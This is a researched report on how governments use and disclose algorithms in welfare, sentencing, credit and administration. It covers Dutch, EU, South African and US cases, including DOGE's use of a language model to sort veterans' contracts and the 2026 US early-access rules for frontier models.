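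The journalists never learned which people in the data had broken the rules, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference in scores between groups was error and how much reflected real differences in rule-breaking. The records came partly from tip-offs and from investigations of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood, so the model could have learned to reproduce the suspicions of earlier investigators.

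### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, would screen new welfare applications for likely errors. It used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how much each input adds to a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city gave Lighthouse Reports the code and documentation as soon as the journalists asked.

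The city also consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents benefit recipients. The data protection officer and Deloitte approved the project, according to the Pulitzer Center. The Participation Council persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, and the city continued anyway. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after officials had worked on Smart Check for years.

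The city had to decide what counted as fair. The table compares its first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship on four common measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who fared worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
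| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Amsterdam measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted needless investigations to burden each group equally. It could not have satisfied every measure of fairness, because an imperfect model that is equal on some measures will be unequal on others if one group's applications really do need investigation more often. Officials chose this measure without a vote of the city council.

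To reduce the bias, the city trained the model to give less weight to past cases in which people with a non-Western nationality had made errors, and more weight to similar cases involving Western nationals. The gap almost disappeared on the city's test data.

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. It was meant to reduce investigations, but it increased them without getting noticeably better at finding applications that needed one. Investigations probably rose partly because more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A higher cut-off could have reduced flags, but it wouldn't have explained why the bias had reversed.

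The two published accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so the comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the evidence of bias. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs ended the project. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. The city had hoped the project would save €2.4 million a year.

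Smart Check was far easier to understand than Rotterdam's model, yet its designers didn't foresee what it would do to new applicants. They needed an independent check to find out, and got one when investigators followed up the flagged applications and recorded which ones had been wrong.

For comparison, Amsterdam also tested the caseworkers Smart Check was meant to replace, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Smart Check's failure therefore offers little support for the idea that human decisions are fairer, though the test shows that a government can measure its officials' bias if it wants to. The city went back to relying on caseworkers and has postponed its promised report on human bias several times.

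### What the algorithm register contains

The Dutch government launched a national algorithm register in December 2022. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a user study for the interior ministry, describes the register's aim as allowing citizens, organisations and the media to follow the government's use of algorithms critically.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines one municipality's register entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. The entry lists the data Avola uses and the articles of law it applies. It states that caseworkers have discretion over the final decision and explains how to complain or request more information. It also states that the municipality has assessed the tool's effects on privacy and fundamental rights. A claimant could learn from the entry that the system exists and roughly what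 rule it follows, but not why her application failed.

The Algorithm Register still lists Amsterdam's Smart Check, marked as out of use, with three impact assessments. The English version is a machine translation and describes the tool as helping staff decide "whether a life support application is research-worthy", meaning whether a welfare application should be investigated.

According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), the register had 1,450 descriptions of algorithms by 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025, and 513 public bodies had joined. The dashboard lists 41 of the systems as high-risk AI, 653 as "impactful" and 757 as other algorithms. Some are simple, such as a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first.

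AI Equilibrium gives an earlier count of 1,245 algorithms from 289 organisations, citing a December 2025 analysis by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. The total fits the official dashboard, which had 1,225 descriptions that November and 1,306 in December. By then 491 organisations had joined the register, so the 289 are presumably those that had published something.

### What is missing from the register

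Publishing is voluntary, and many bodies publish nothing. In June 2026 Amsterdam had 69 entries, while Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht had joined without adding any. Almost no regional public health services had joined. Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* reports that when the register reached about 1,000 entries, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that more than half of municipalities and more than three quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered no algorithms.

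The number of missing systems is harder to establish, because nobody has a full list to compare with the register. The Netherlands Court of Audit came closest to compiling one in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). It surveyed 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems, and found only 5 percent of them in the register. However, 167 of the systems were still experiments, which may explain some of the absences. Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, estimated that public bodies had published just 2 percent of their impactful algorithms.

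The bodies also classify their own systems, and the Court of Audit found that they have an incentive to rate them as low risk because a higher rating brings stricter European rules. *Netherlands* (2026), a survey of Dutch law on automated administrative decisions, points out that the law has no general definition of such a decision. The bodies therefore get little guidance from it. AI Equilibrium reports that municipalities have given the same type of system different ratings. A reader who searches only the high-risk entries could therefore miss one town's system even though a neighbouring town rates the same type as high risk.

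Many entries also lack evidence that anyone has examined the system's effects. The Data Protection Authority found that almost none included a fundamental rights assessment. AI Equilibrium, a newsletter again citing Algorithm Audit, reports that 53 percent of high-impact algorithms had no impact assessment. Both findings could be true if many bodies assess privacy but not other rights. The newsletter confuses SyRI with the childcare model, however, so its second-hand figure may be inaccurate. Where the field is empty, a body may still have done an assessment that readers can't find.

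*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) reports that the British government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for all central departments in 2024. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. But by January 2025 departments had published only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The voluntary Dutch register is much larger, partly because it includes municipalities and simpler software. A legal duty achieves little if nobody enforces it, though the British duty at least gave the committee a requirement to hold departments to.

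A Dutch proposal on the government's consultation website, Internetconsultatie.nl, would make publishing in the register mandatory. The EU's AI Act also requires a public database of high-risk AI systems, but systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. People who deal with the police or the immigration service would have a particular interest in those entries.

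### Objections to full disclosure

An algorithm register contains descriptions, but a government could also publish its training data, its models and how officials use the scores. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) starts from this idea, considers four objections and concludes that only oversight bodies should normally have full access.

One objection is privacy, because training data about welfare can include people's debts, relationships and mental health, and companies could reuse it for other purposes. De Laat would let oversight bodies see the data but not the public. As a compromise, Amsterdam ran journalists' tests of its model on the city's own computers and gave them only the totals. The journalists still had to place some trust in the city, since it could have altered the results. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own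 earlier figures exactly.

The state's defence of SyRI relied on the danger that people would game the model by learning what it flags and avoiding it. This concern is reasonable when an input is easy to change. For example, a couple who knew that mismatched records added points could make the records match while still hiding an income. But evasion is often burdensome, as de Laat notes, and people can't change some inputs at all, such as age, which Rotterdam's model weighted most heavily. An agency can also publish a model's inputs without the exact points and cut-off.

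De Laat also worries that publication could stigmatise people. If a tax authority announced that foreign citizens received higher risk scores, the public might conclude that they cheat more. In the childcare case, though, secrecy mainly protected the tax authority. The parents were already under suspicion, and they couldn't challenge the use of nationality until they knew about it.

Trade secrecy affects governments as well as companies, because public bodies buy software or hire firms to build it. De Laat suggests that oversight bodies could inspect such models under a promise of confidentiality. Public bodies can also refuse to buy a system they aren't allowed to disclose. Rotterdam built its model with help from the consulting firm Accenture and was still able to release it.

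The remaining objection is that publishing a model is pointless if nobody can understand it. De Laat cites boosting, the method Rotterdam used, as a technique that makes models more accurate but harder to understand. He suggests either testing a finished model to see which inputs influenced its results or choosing a type of model that people can understand from the start, even if it is less accurate. The tests in Rotterdam took the first approach and Smart Check took the second, and both gave outsiders a much better understanding than the code alone would have.

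De Laat's conclusion depends on oversight bodies doing their job. Rotterdam's Court of Audit identified fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to discrimination. But Australia's Ombudsman obtained the crucial legal advice on Robodebt and still published the government's assurance that the scheme was lawful. If only an overseer can see a model, the public has to trust the overseer instead of the agency. As the Dutch journalists show, giving outside researchers controlled access and letting them publish what they find can reduce that dependence.

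### Can a register help someone contest a decision?

A claimant who wants to use the register must first know which system handled her file. Waag's *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, a guide for people who help clients of public services, suggests looking up the algorithm that affected a client and reading what safeguards exist. Waag also warns that visibility matters only if people know how to use it. The search would be much easier if the letter about a claimant's benefit named the system and linked to its entry. She could then see what data the system should have used, and might notice that it had used another person's data.

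The counts of entries and missing assessments can't show whether anyone has won an appeal this way. The best-known Dutch cases don't help much, because most of the events happened before the register existed. Lawyers and journalists exposed how parents claiming childcare benefits were treated, civil rights groups took SyRI to court, and information requests gave outsiders access to the models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam.

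People may still need such requests to see more than an entry's summary. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had to file them with ten large municipalities to ask for their impact assessments. According to its *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in city counsels* (2025), at least two, including Utrecht, missed the legal deadline. A claimant with six weeks to object to a decision could run out of time before the documents arrived.

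The register may have helped officials more than claimants so far. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, the government reported that awareness of responsible AI use had grown since the register began, and partly credited the register. This is the government's own assessment, but it is plausible because a public body has to find out what systems it uses before it can describe them.

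## Court rulings on the right to an explanation

An entry in an algorithm register describes how a system is meant to work in general. To contest a decision about her, a claimant also needs to know how the system handled her case, and the office or its contractor may refuse to tell her. People have challenged such refusals in court, and judges have ruled very differently on what the person was owed.

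### A secret score at a sentencing in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five crimes and alleged that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any role in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, but its developer said he hadn't designed it for sentencing. The judge sent Loomis to prison, citing the scores, his record and the seriousness of the crime.

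Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check a score whose formula was a trade secret. According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the state replied that he had seen his scores and the answers behind them, and could have challenged any mistakes. Checking those answers could have revealed an arrest that never happened, but not whether the formula gave a real arrest too much weight.

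All seven justices of the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Eric Loomis on 13 July 2016, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). They reasoned that his COMPAS score hadn't determined the result because the sentencing judge had independent grounds, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that judges could keep considering COMPAS scores, but only with written warnings attached. The warnings had to state that the company kept its weighting secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it rated minority offenders' risk too high. The court also barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone, or for how long.

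A warning of this kind gives a judge a reason to distrust the score but doesn't show how far off the score may be, or in which direction. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk of minority offenders reoffending still can't tell whether it has done so for the defendant being sentenced. The rule that a score must not be decisive is also hard to enforce, since a judge can nearly always name other grounds for a sentence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

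Disclosure could have helped a great deal here. Rost cites research in which COMPAS predicted reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers, and a ProPublica investigation which found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Outsiders made both findings by comparing scores with what people later did, which gave them an independent check on the tool as a whole. Loomis could not learn from either finding why he had scored as he did.

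American law requires more explanation when a lender turns someone down for a loan. The lender must give the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Someone denied a credit card may therefore learn more about the decision than Loomis could about a score used in sentencing him to prison.

### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She complained under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court found that the agency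 had neither given her this information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. When she tried to enforce that decision, a second Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what information the agency had to give her.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the right to an explanation. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. According to the judgment, as quoted by the privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the information must be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

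The words "actually applied" matter in a case like this one. A general account of how the agency rates people would not have explained why a customer with a good score got a refusal. She needed to know what had happened to her own data, and an account of that would either resolve the contradiction or expose a mistake. (The same requirement would be hard to meet with an explanation written by a language model, unless somebody could show that it described how the model had really decided.)

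The court also dealt with trade secrets, which had kept Loomis from seeing the formula used in his case. A company that wants to keep something secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. A country can't have a law that refuses access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The customer may still never see the formula, but the decision will be made by a public body that has seen it, whereas the Wisconsin justices ruled in Loomis's case without seeing the formula.

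The ruling has limits. The EU court interpreted the law and left the Austrian court to decide the dispute. The right it described covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects, so an organisation may avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. The same court had made this harder in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it. The GDPR applies to welfare offices as well as companies, but a separate EU law governs data in criminal cases, so a European defendant in Loomis's position couldn't simply rely on the phone ruling.

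### The nearest case that would have passed

The EU court suggested that one suitable way to explain a decision could be to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

Suppose that *x* is the applicant's file and *f* is the rule that turns a file into a decision. A counterfactual explanation is another possible file, *x′*, which is as close as possible to *x* but gets a different decision:

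> minimise *d(x, x′)*, subject to *f(x′) ≠ f(x)*

Here *d* measures the distance between two files. A program can look for *x′* by changing the inputs and rerunning the system, much as the journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model. The program doesn't need access to the system's inner workings, so the method works on a model that nobody understands, and the owner can keep most of the formula secret.

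For example, imagine a lender with this invented rule, which passes anyone who scores at least 30:

> score = income in thousands of euros + half the years at the current address − 4 for each missed payment

An applicant earns €28,000, has lived at her address for four years and has missed one payment. She scores 28 + 2 − 4 = 26, so the lender refuses her. At least three changes would have got her approved.

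| Change | New score | What she could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 28 + 2 − 0 = 30 | Show that the record is wrong, or wait for it to lapse |
| Income of €32,000 | 32 + 2 − 4 = 30 | Earn €4,000 more |
| Twelve years at her address | 28 + 6 − 4 = 30 | Stay for another eight years |

The rows all truly explain the same refusal, but they point to different remedies. Which one is "nearest" depends on how the programmer compares a missed payment with a thousand euros. If each missed payment and each thousand euros counts as one step, removing the missed payment takes one step and raising the income takes four, so the letter will mention the missed payment. Another common approach is to divide each change by how much people typically differ on that item. If incomes typically differ by €10,000 and missed payments by half a payment, the income change has a distance of 4,000 ÷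 10,000 = 0.4 and the missed payment a distance of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The lender will now tell her to earn more, even though its rule hasn't changed.

### What the applicant still doesn't know

A counterfactual explanation assumes that the applicant's file is correct. If the missed payment belongs to somebody with a similar name, the applicant should have scored 30 and passed. A letter that mentions the missed payment would probably lead her to the mistake. If the letter instead says she would have passed with an income of €32,000, that is just as true of her file, but she might look for a better-paid job. The EU court's ruling offers more protection than the counterfactual alone, because the company must also say which data it used.

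She also can't tell from her letter whether the rule is fair. Suppose a man with no missed payments earns €29,000 but moved house last month. He scores 29 and fails. His neighbour earns €24,000 and has missed a payment, but has lived in the same house for 20 years, and passes with 24 + 10 − 4 = 30. The lender could truthfully tell the man that he would have passed with an income of €30,000. He wouldn't learn from this that the lender had preferred someone with a lower income and a worse payment record, or that its rule disadvantages anyone who has recently moved. If migrants move more often than other people, the rule may also discriminate against them, and nobody could learn that from one applicant's letter.

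People could learn more by comparing letters. Someone who is told that either €4,000 more income or one fewer missed payment would have been enough can work out that the lender counts a missed payment as at least as bad as €4,000 of lost income. With enough letters, a campaign group could reconstruct much of a simple rule like this one. A complicated learned model would require far more letters, and the group still wouldn't know how many people the office had wrongly refused. The Dutch judges in the SyRI case wanted outsiders to be able to check a risk model for discrimination, and letters to individuals are a slow and unreliable way to do that.

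### South Africa's automated grant checks

A South African case shows that a true explanation can be of little use when the rule itself is bad. In May 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for working-age adults without enough to live on. It now pays R370 a month (about US$23 in August 2026). From April 2022, people could apply only online. Software looked for their names in government databases, including those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, and checked how much money had gone into their bank accounts that month.

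An applicant failed the bank check if their deposits came to more than R624, whatever the money was for. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, gives the examples of a temporary loan and of money received on someone else's behalf. Suppose a woman with no income received R900 to keep for her sister. The agency could have correctly told her that she would have passed with deposits of R624 or less, and she would have understood the rule, but she still would not have received the grant.

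A think tank and a campaign group, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations in the High Court in Pretoria. On 23 January 2025 the judge, Leonard Twala, found for them on most points. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, gave these reasons:

- Many of the poorest people have no smartphone or internet access. The government had argued that they could borrow a phone from a friend or their village chief, which Twala thought irrelevant.
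- Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date, and people failed because of records that no longer described them. Twala called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's databases up to date.
- The "fully automated" bank check treated any deposit as income. Twala ruled that income means money a person regularly gets from work, business or investments.
- People who appealed couldn't submit new evidence, so the woman in the example couldn't have shown that the money was her sister's. The government conceded during the case that its appeals were too narrow.

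The government had good reason to want the checks, because millions of people apply and some of them do so dishonestly. The National Treasury said that no other method could prove people's income as reliably. It also argued that better appeals would correct the mistakes, and that ignoring irregular payments could cost up to R60 billion a year. Twala agreed that a scheme this large needs safeguards against fraud. But he concluded that officials were using these checks to exclude eligible people and save money, which breached the constitutional rights to equality and social security. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, but it had budgeted for 10.5 million.

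Twala declared the database and bank checks invalid, along with the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence. The court could do this without anyone explaining a complicated model, because the lawyers could read the rule in the regulations and people who had lost the grant gave sworn statements about what had happened to them. As in the Robodebt case, the applicants knew facts about their own lives that the software had got wrong, but here they could also show the judge the written rule behind the errors.

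The government appealed the High Court's order, and in South Africa an appeal normally suspends such an order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Its judges questioned whether the online system unfairly shut out applicants too poor to own a phone, as Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa*, while the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the judges still hadn't ruled three months later. About eight million people receive the grant, and the government has postponed its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules.

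### Following advice from the state

Philosophers and computer scientists who favour counterfactual explanations argue that these give people more control over their lives, because someone who knows what to change can plan. Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, disputes this in *Beyond Transparency*. She accepts that a correct counterfactual helps people get what they want, but argues that it also gives the state more power over them. They have to take the advice on trust, because they can't see the reasons for the decision or find out why the system offered this remedy and not another.

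Pamuk imagines a child protection system that advises parents on how to keep their child, for example by turning up on time to appointments, giving up alcohol or moving house. Parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. By changing their lives to fit the system's patterns, they would also make it look more accurate, and so harder to reform. A letter about what parents should change also presents the decision against them as a result of their own shortcomings, without raising the question of whether the state should judge families this way at all.

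Pamuk acknowledges that human officials also tell people what to change. But a parent can argue with a social worker, whose advice is also more likely to make sense to her. The distinction is fair, although an overworked official may refuse to discuss the matter, and a well-run office could let people question the software's advice.

Much of the dependence comes from keeping the rule secret. If the applicant in the lending example had the formula, she would depend far less on the lender's advice, because she could work out all three remedies herself and choose between them. France gives people something close to this. Since 2016, anyone affected by a public body's decision that relied on an algorithm has been able to ask for the data and weights the algorithm used in their case, even if an official made the final decision. There are exceptions, such as national security.

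Pamuk doesn't think full disclosure solves the problem, however. Citizens would need experts to interpret the details of a complicated model, and many of those experts work for the companies that build such systems. Pamuk would instead require officials to justify the whole system in public by explaining what they built it to achieve, how well it does this, and who gains or loses. Voters could then reject the justification. In South Africa, officials would have had to defend a bank check that kept spending down by turning away people who qualified. Claimants would still need individual explanations, because they couldn't learn from a public justification why their own applications failed.

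### Whether reasons help people accept or contest decisions

Some evidence suggests that people more readily accept decisions that go against them when they are given reasons. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on the work of the psychologist Tom Tyler to argue that an explanation people can understand helps by showing that the authority has treated them neutrally and with respect. In his best-known research, Tyler surveyed people in Chicago in the 1980s about their dealings with the police and the courts. Those dealings were with other people, so the effect may be weaker when the reasons come in an automated letter.

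People may also accept a reason that explains nothing. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published an experiment in which a researcher asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the job was small, 60 percent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 93 percent agreed if the researcher said they had to make some copies, which was obvious. About as many agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush. The empty reason made no difference when the job was large. People who have lost a benefit have much more at stake, so they would probably read the reason more carefully. But a government that measured its explanations by how few people complained could end up sending letters that soothe people without explaining the decision.

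To contest a decision, a person needs an effective way to appeal as well as an explanation. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that campaigners in the South African appeal argued that the databases were wrong about a third of the time and that 99 percent of appeals by grant applicants failed. These are one side's figures, and a high failure rate could mean that most refusals were correct. A greater worry is that when appellants can't submit new evidence, the tribunal sees much the same information that led to the refusal, so even an excellent explanation would be of little use to them.

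### What Article 86 of the AI Act grants

The EU's AI Act adds a right that covers decisions in which an official takes part. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation when an organisation has based a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal effects, or affect them just as significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include many that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for welfare benefits, as well as systems for credit scoring and various systems used in policing, migration and the courts. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right.

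Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the EU has postponed its rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so claimants can't rely on it with any confidence before then.

Even then, the Act won't cover every automated decision. Software that only carries out rules people wrote isn't meant to count as AI under the Act. Robodebt's division by 26 and a bank check like South Africa's would probably both fall outside it. A European who lost a benefit through a rule that simple would have to use the GDPR instead, and might first have to prove that no official had played a real part in the decision.

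## The US federal government's use and oversight of AI in 2025 and 2026

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Europe's right to an explanation. Americans learn about their government's use of AI mostly from what agencies publish and what journalists, lawyers and members of Congress can obtain from them. In 2025 and 2026, federal officials used language models for work such as sorting contracts and drafting regulations. They also became more involved in deciding who could use the most capable new models, and when. The public often couldn't find out how officials did either of these things, sometimes because of the models themselves, but more often because an official knew the answer and withheld it.

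### What the federal inventory discloses

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* recounts that the first Trump administration ordered agencies in 2020 to list their uses of AI. Later administrations kept the requirement. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 list at 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. FedScoop, a government technology news site, found only roughly 40 agencies in the published list, presumably because some of the 56 had nothing to list individually.

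The government's use of AI probably didn't double in a year. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who had analysed the list, told FedScoop that the increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from the large growth in NASA's list. Most uses across the government were still pilots or hadn't started.

Each entry names a use of AI and describes the problem it addresses, the system's output and its stage of development. It also records whether the agency rates the use as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that analyses the entries, counts 445 high-impact uses, or about 12 percent of the total. Agencies have to test a high-impact system, assess its effects on people's rights, arrange an independent review, monitor the system,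 and let people appeal decisions that go against them. For each of these safeguards, roughly seven in ten agencies gave no information.

A blank in an agency's list doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, because agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place and were preparing their lists months before that. But a claimant who looks up the system used in refusing her claim will often find nothing there about how to appeal.

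The list also leaves out a good deal. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, the page on which the White House's budget office introduces the list, asks other agencies to post only uses they can release publicly. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excuses them from listing every use of ordinary commercial software. An agency only certifies once a year that such uses exist, unless it rates one as high-impact. This is sensible for a spam filter, but an official who pastes case files into a commercial chatbot might be using it to settle people's claims, and that use would appear in the list only if the agency noticed it and correctly rated it as high-impact.

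An annual inventory is also slow. In 2025 the government used a language model to help pick contracts to cancel, and that work ended long before the year's inventory came out.

### The model that sorted veterans' contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides healthcare to millions of military veterans. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk, looked for VA contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who worked at DOGE for nearly two months, wrote a program that sent contracts to a language model and asked which were "munchable", meaning the VA could do without them. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that Lavingia had no experience of government procurement or healthcare.

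The model received Lavingia's instructions and the opening part of each contract. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints some of the instructions. The model had to describe who each contract was with, what it provided and who benefited. It also had to label contracts "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation, if they didn't directly support patient care, and to spare computer systems that did. ProPublica found that neither Lavingia nor the model had the knowledge to apply this test, and that the instructions were unclear and contradictory. One contract the model marked for cancellation supplied internet access, which the department needs.

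The program used cheap, outdated models that misstated the value of contracts, a mistake anyone could have caught by looking up the prices. According to ProPublica, the models valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", but the VA reported cancelling nearly 600 in total, so officials did not cancel everything on the list. The department said its staff, including contracting experts, reviewed contracts several times before it cancelled any. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes. Outsiders still can't tell how many of the cancelled contracts the model had picked, or whether reviewers read the contracts themselves or only the model's summaries.

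The VA had not disclosed that AI was involved. The public learned of it in June 2025 because a source gave ProPublica the code and the list of contracts, and its reporters asked specialists to examine them. Lavingia gave the reporters an interview and published the full instructions online, where they are far easier to inspect than Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. But reading a language model's instructions isn't enough to predict its results. Two people could agree on what "directly supporting patient care" means and still not know how the model would classify a contract for hospital laundry.

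The cancellations were harder to trace than the instructions. ProPublica reports that members of Congress repeatedly asked which contracts the VA had ended and got incomplete and inaccurate lists. Democratic staff on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs found 655 in their own review, dozens more than on the department's earlier lists. The department could have supplied a correct list without understanding how a language model works. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King then asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, and ProPublica quotes their complaint that the use of AI added "an entire new level of unease".

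### Drafting regulations with AI

Kulveit and colleagues imagined governments letting AI write laws until people needed AI to read them. The Transportation Department has taken an early step in that direction. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, citing department records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to write regulations with AI. Daniel Cohen, a department lawyer, had invited colleagues to a demonstration of tools that would help them write rules "better and faster". Gregory Zerzan, the general counsel, said at a later meeting that President Trump was "very excited about this initiative".

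The tool was Gemini, Google's language model. At the demonstration, the presenter gave it the topic of a rule, and it produced a document that resembled a proposed regulation but lacked the legal text. The presenter expected Gemini to do most of the writing and staff to check the result. Zerzan told the later meeting that the department's rules didn't need to be perfect, only "good enough". By then the department had used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, according to a staff member quoted in ScheerPost's *Government by AI* (2026), which reprints ProPublica's article.

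American law gives the public some protection whether a person or an AI drafts a rule. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency didn't justify it. An airline mechanic who sees that a proposal calls for inspecting the wrong part can point out the mistake in a comment.

AI-written justifications for a rule are a greater worry than AI-written rule text. Suppose a draft requires airlines to inspect a part after every 500 hours of flight and includes a paragraph justifying the number. If an engineer chose 500, somebody can ask her why, and she may mention test results or an accident. If Gemini produced both the number and the paragraph, and a busy lawyer found them plausible, the department would have published a reason that nobody there had relied on. Human officials also invent reasons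 afterwards, as the psychologists' experiments with photographs suggest, but somebody in the department usually knows what the argument was about. Agencies don't normally have to mark the passages that AI wrote, so readers can't tell which ones to check most carefully.

So far there is only a plan to use AI to write rules and one reported draft, and it may save staff a lot of dull work. The public learned about it because uneasy employees talked to a reporter. If a department needed fewer employees to write its rules, fewer people would be able to alert the press.

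### Early access to the strongest models

The government's role in overseeing AI changed quickly in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a system with three parts:

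- The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
- Officials work with the developers to choose those partners, who get the model before the public does.

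The order states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, and restored them on 1 July.

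On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "bad news". RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The administration cleared a general release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

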